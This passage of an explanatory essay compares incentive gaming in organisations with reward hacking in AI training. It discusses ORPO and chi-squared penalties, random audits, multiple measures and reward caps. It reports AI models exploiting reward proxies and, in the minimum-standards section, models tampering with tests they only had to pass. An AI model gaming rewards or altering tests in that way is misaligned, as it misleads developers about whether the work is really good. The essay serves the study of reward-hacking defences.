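Replacing the proxy can also restart the problem, in a cycle that John and colleagues call the *proxy treadmill*. Agents find a way around a measure, the principal changes it, and the agents look for a way around the new one. The cycle can still be worthwhile. Drug companies and regulators went through many such rounds in the twentieth century, and medicines became much safer.

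The first organisation to stop pursuing a proxy may put itself at a disadvantage. Princeton University tried to halt grade inflation, but no other university followed. Students began to rank Princeton lower, and it eventually gave up the policy. An AI company that trains less on users' approval could face the same difficulty if its competitors do not.

AI developers have one clear advantage in being able to return to an earlier model. OpenAI restored the previous version of GPT-4o in about a day. A firm that cancels a bonus can't easily recover lost customers or change what its staff have come to believe about their jobs. Ending Hanoi's rat bounty put more rats on the streets.

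### Staying close to normal behaviour

Another approach is to penalise a model for departing from behaviour that developers already accept. A KL penalty does this, but it can miss rare, extreme answers. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw and colleagues, 2025) proposes a different penalty, which *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (Liu, Sun and Zheng, 2026) explains and extends.

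Laidlaw and colleagues start from a *reference policy*, such as the model's behaviour before training. They assume that the proxy and the target have a correlation of r in the situations and actions that this policy produces. Elsewhere the two may differ by any amount. They define reward hacking as training on such a proxy that leaves the target lower than under the reference policy. By this standard, the imaginary shop's stricter return policy was hacking, because it reduced profit. A return policy that raised profit only slightly would not count as hacking, even though a better size guide could have raised it much more.

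Their method, called ORPO, trains the model to maximise:

proxy reward − λ × √χ²

The χ² (chi-squared) divergence compares how often the new policy and the reference policy take each action in each situation. It is the sum of the squared changes in probability, each divided by the reference policy's probability. The weight λ is larger when the correlation r is weaker.

Dividing by the old probability makes χ² very sensitive to behaviour that used to be rare. In the earlier example, a model gives an absurd answer, scoring above 100,000, once in every 10,000 replies. Its KL divergence was only about 0.0024, but its χ² divergence would be about 10 million.

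Liu and colleagues train the model for the worst target that is consistent with the assumed correlation. They put the proxy and the target on a scale where each has an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 under the reference policy. If training raises the proxy by g, they prove that the target changes by at least:

r × g − √(1 − r²) × √(χ² − g²)

Suppose r is 0.6 and training raises the proxy by 1. If χ² is 1.25, the formula gives 0.2, so the target is certain to rise. If χ² is 2, it gives −0.2, so the target could fall. Raising the proxy by g requires a χ² of at least g², and the formula penalises only the part of χ² above g².

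Liu and colleagues tested the method on five problems. These included Pan and colleagues' traffic, pandemic and insulin simulations, and a language task in which a model with 70 million parameters supplied the proxy reward and one with 8 billion supplied the target. Their method beat ORPO under the worst-case target, as expected, because they had trained it for that case. They claim only that it was competitive on the actual targets. The traffic and pandemic simulations provide more useful evidence. There, they scored each trained system on 1,000 randomly chosen targets at each of several correlations, and their method had the highest average score and the least variation over a wide range of correlations.

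Part of ORPO's disadvantage came from its implementation. When Liu and colleagues more thoroughly trained its estimate of how far a policy departs from the reference policy, ORPO's worst-case results improved, and its policies took fewer actions that the reference policy never took.

Such actions are the main gap in the guarantee, because a correlation measured under normal behaviour gives no information about them. Liu and colleagues excluded runs containing them from the evaluation and reported separately how common they were. The method also needs a value for r, which developers can't calculate without knowing the target. The researchers tried several values and kept the one with the best worst-case result. The chosen value ranged from 0.3 for traffic to 0.9 for insulin.

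Managers use looser versions of this idea. MIT Sloan Management Review mentions organisations that automatically review teams for repeatedly exceeding their targets, and describes how Amazon looks for sudden bursts of five-star reviews from accounts that have bought very little. It presents these as illustrations and doesn't report how often the checks are right.

Such checks need care, because penalising every unusually large gain in Chicago's school tests would have punished good teachers. The checks also depend on normal behaviour being acceptable. Where opening unwanted accounts had become routine at Wells Fargo, a banker who refused would have been the outlier. In both fields, unusual behaviour is a good reason to check someone's work but a weaker reason to impose an automatic penalty.

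### Random audits

Random audits are among the best-supported remedies in both fields. MIT Sloan Management Review compares them with *noise injection*, in which engineers randomly switch off some of a model's connections during training, or rotate and blur its images, so that it can't rely on accidental patterns. The comparison is loose, because noise injection changes how a model learns from the labels it already has, while an audit adds new information about whether the work was good.

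A closer equivalent is checking a random sample of a model's answers and using the results in training. This removed most of the wrong answers in Moya and colleagues' experiment, although real audits would probably help less.

The article's strongest management evidence comes from the tax research it cites. In one study, each dollar the American tax authority spent on random audits brought in up to $6 of extra revenue by deterring evasion. In other research, randomly audited taxpayers complied better for at least five years. The rest of the article's evidence is illustrative. It mentions JPMorgan Chase's random compliance checks and the US Food and Drug Administration's surprise inspections of drug factories, but gives no figures for how much either reduced misconduct.

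Tax is a favourable case for auditing because the law defines taxable income and an auditor can compare a tax return with other records. An audit of a call centre's logs could catch a handler who records each call twice, but it wouldn't catch one who hurries callers unless the auditor also asked the callers whether their problems had been solved.

Audits also work differently in the two fields. A taxpayer may be honest because an audit is possible, so checking a few people can influence many. A model in training gets no warning of audits unless its developers supply one, and for an audit to change the model's behaviour, they have to feed the results back into training or fix the faulty check. Developers may therefore need to audit a much larger share of the work than a tax authority does.

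### Several measures at once

Staff with a call-length target have less reason to hang up on callers if their employer also measures how many problems they solve. Using several measures also reduced surrogation in Choi and colleagues' experiments. Coste and colleagues found that groups of reward models reduced overoptimisation, but the group that Liu and colleagues tested on their language task gave only a limited improvement over the reference policy. Neth points out that a set of proxies can still leave out something important that nobody knows how to measure.

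John and colleagues also point out that anyone who ranks options consistently has to combine the measures into a single order, even without writing down a formula. The weights then matter as much as the measures, as they probably did when OpenAI added users' clicks to GPT-4o's rewards. A guardrail is safer in this respect because no gain elsewhere can justify breaking it.

Netflix is MIT Sloan Management Review's main example of balancing several measures. In 2023 the company switched from hours viewed to "views", which are hours viewed divided by running time. Someone who finishes a ten-hour series now counts the same as someone who finishes a two-hour film, instead of five times as much. This may well be fairer, but it replaces one measure with another, and the only evidence that it tracks satisfaction better is Netflix's own statement.

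More complicated measures also need more checking. In 2012 JPMorgan Chase lost over $6 billion on trades whose risk it had assessed with a sophisticated model. Spreadsheet errors made the risk look half as large as it was, and traders manipulated some of the prices that went into the model. The article advises using only measures that an organisation can check. One case can't show that a simpler measure would have prevented the loss, but the advice is reasonable for AI developers too. A rubric with 50 criteria is of little use if nobody has time to check which criteria a model is exploiting.

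### Minimum standards and weaker incentives

A firm can also reward people for reaching a minimum standard and give them nothing extra for exceeding it. In MIT Sloan Management Review's example, a customer service department has to resolve 85% of inquiries within 24 hours and can then concentrate on other things. AI developers can similarly cap a reward, which prevents a few very large scores from dominating training.

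A cap removes the reason to go beyond the limit but not the reason to cheat to reach it. English ambulance services "corrected" response times to just under eight minutes, and AI models have tampered with tests they only needed to pass. The four-hour target for emergency departments shows that a minimum standard can still do a lot of good, since waits and deaths both fell.

The article contrasts minimum standards with Wells Fargo's goal of eight products per customer. But a minimum standard can cause the same fear of falling short that drove many of the bank's employees to cheat. Such a standard is safer when people can reach it honestly and the penalty for narrowly missing it is small.

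The economic case for weaker incentives depends partly on people doing unmeasured work without a bonus. For an AI model, a weaker incentive means less training on the reward or a larger penalty for changing its behaviour during training. Either can limit the harm from a bad proxy.

Weakening an incentive has different effects in the two fields. An employee on a fixed salary still has professional pride, colleagues and a manager who may notice poor work, so a school that abolishes a bonus for test results can reasonably expect its teachers to keep teaching. A lightly trained model depends on what it learned beforehand, and Anthropic traced most of the bad behaviour in one of its investigations to that earlier stage. A developer who weakens a reward therefore has to find another way to teach the model what the reward was supposed to teach.
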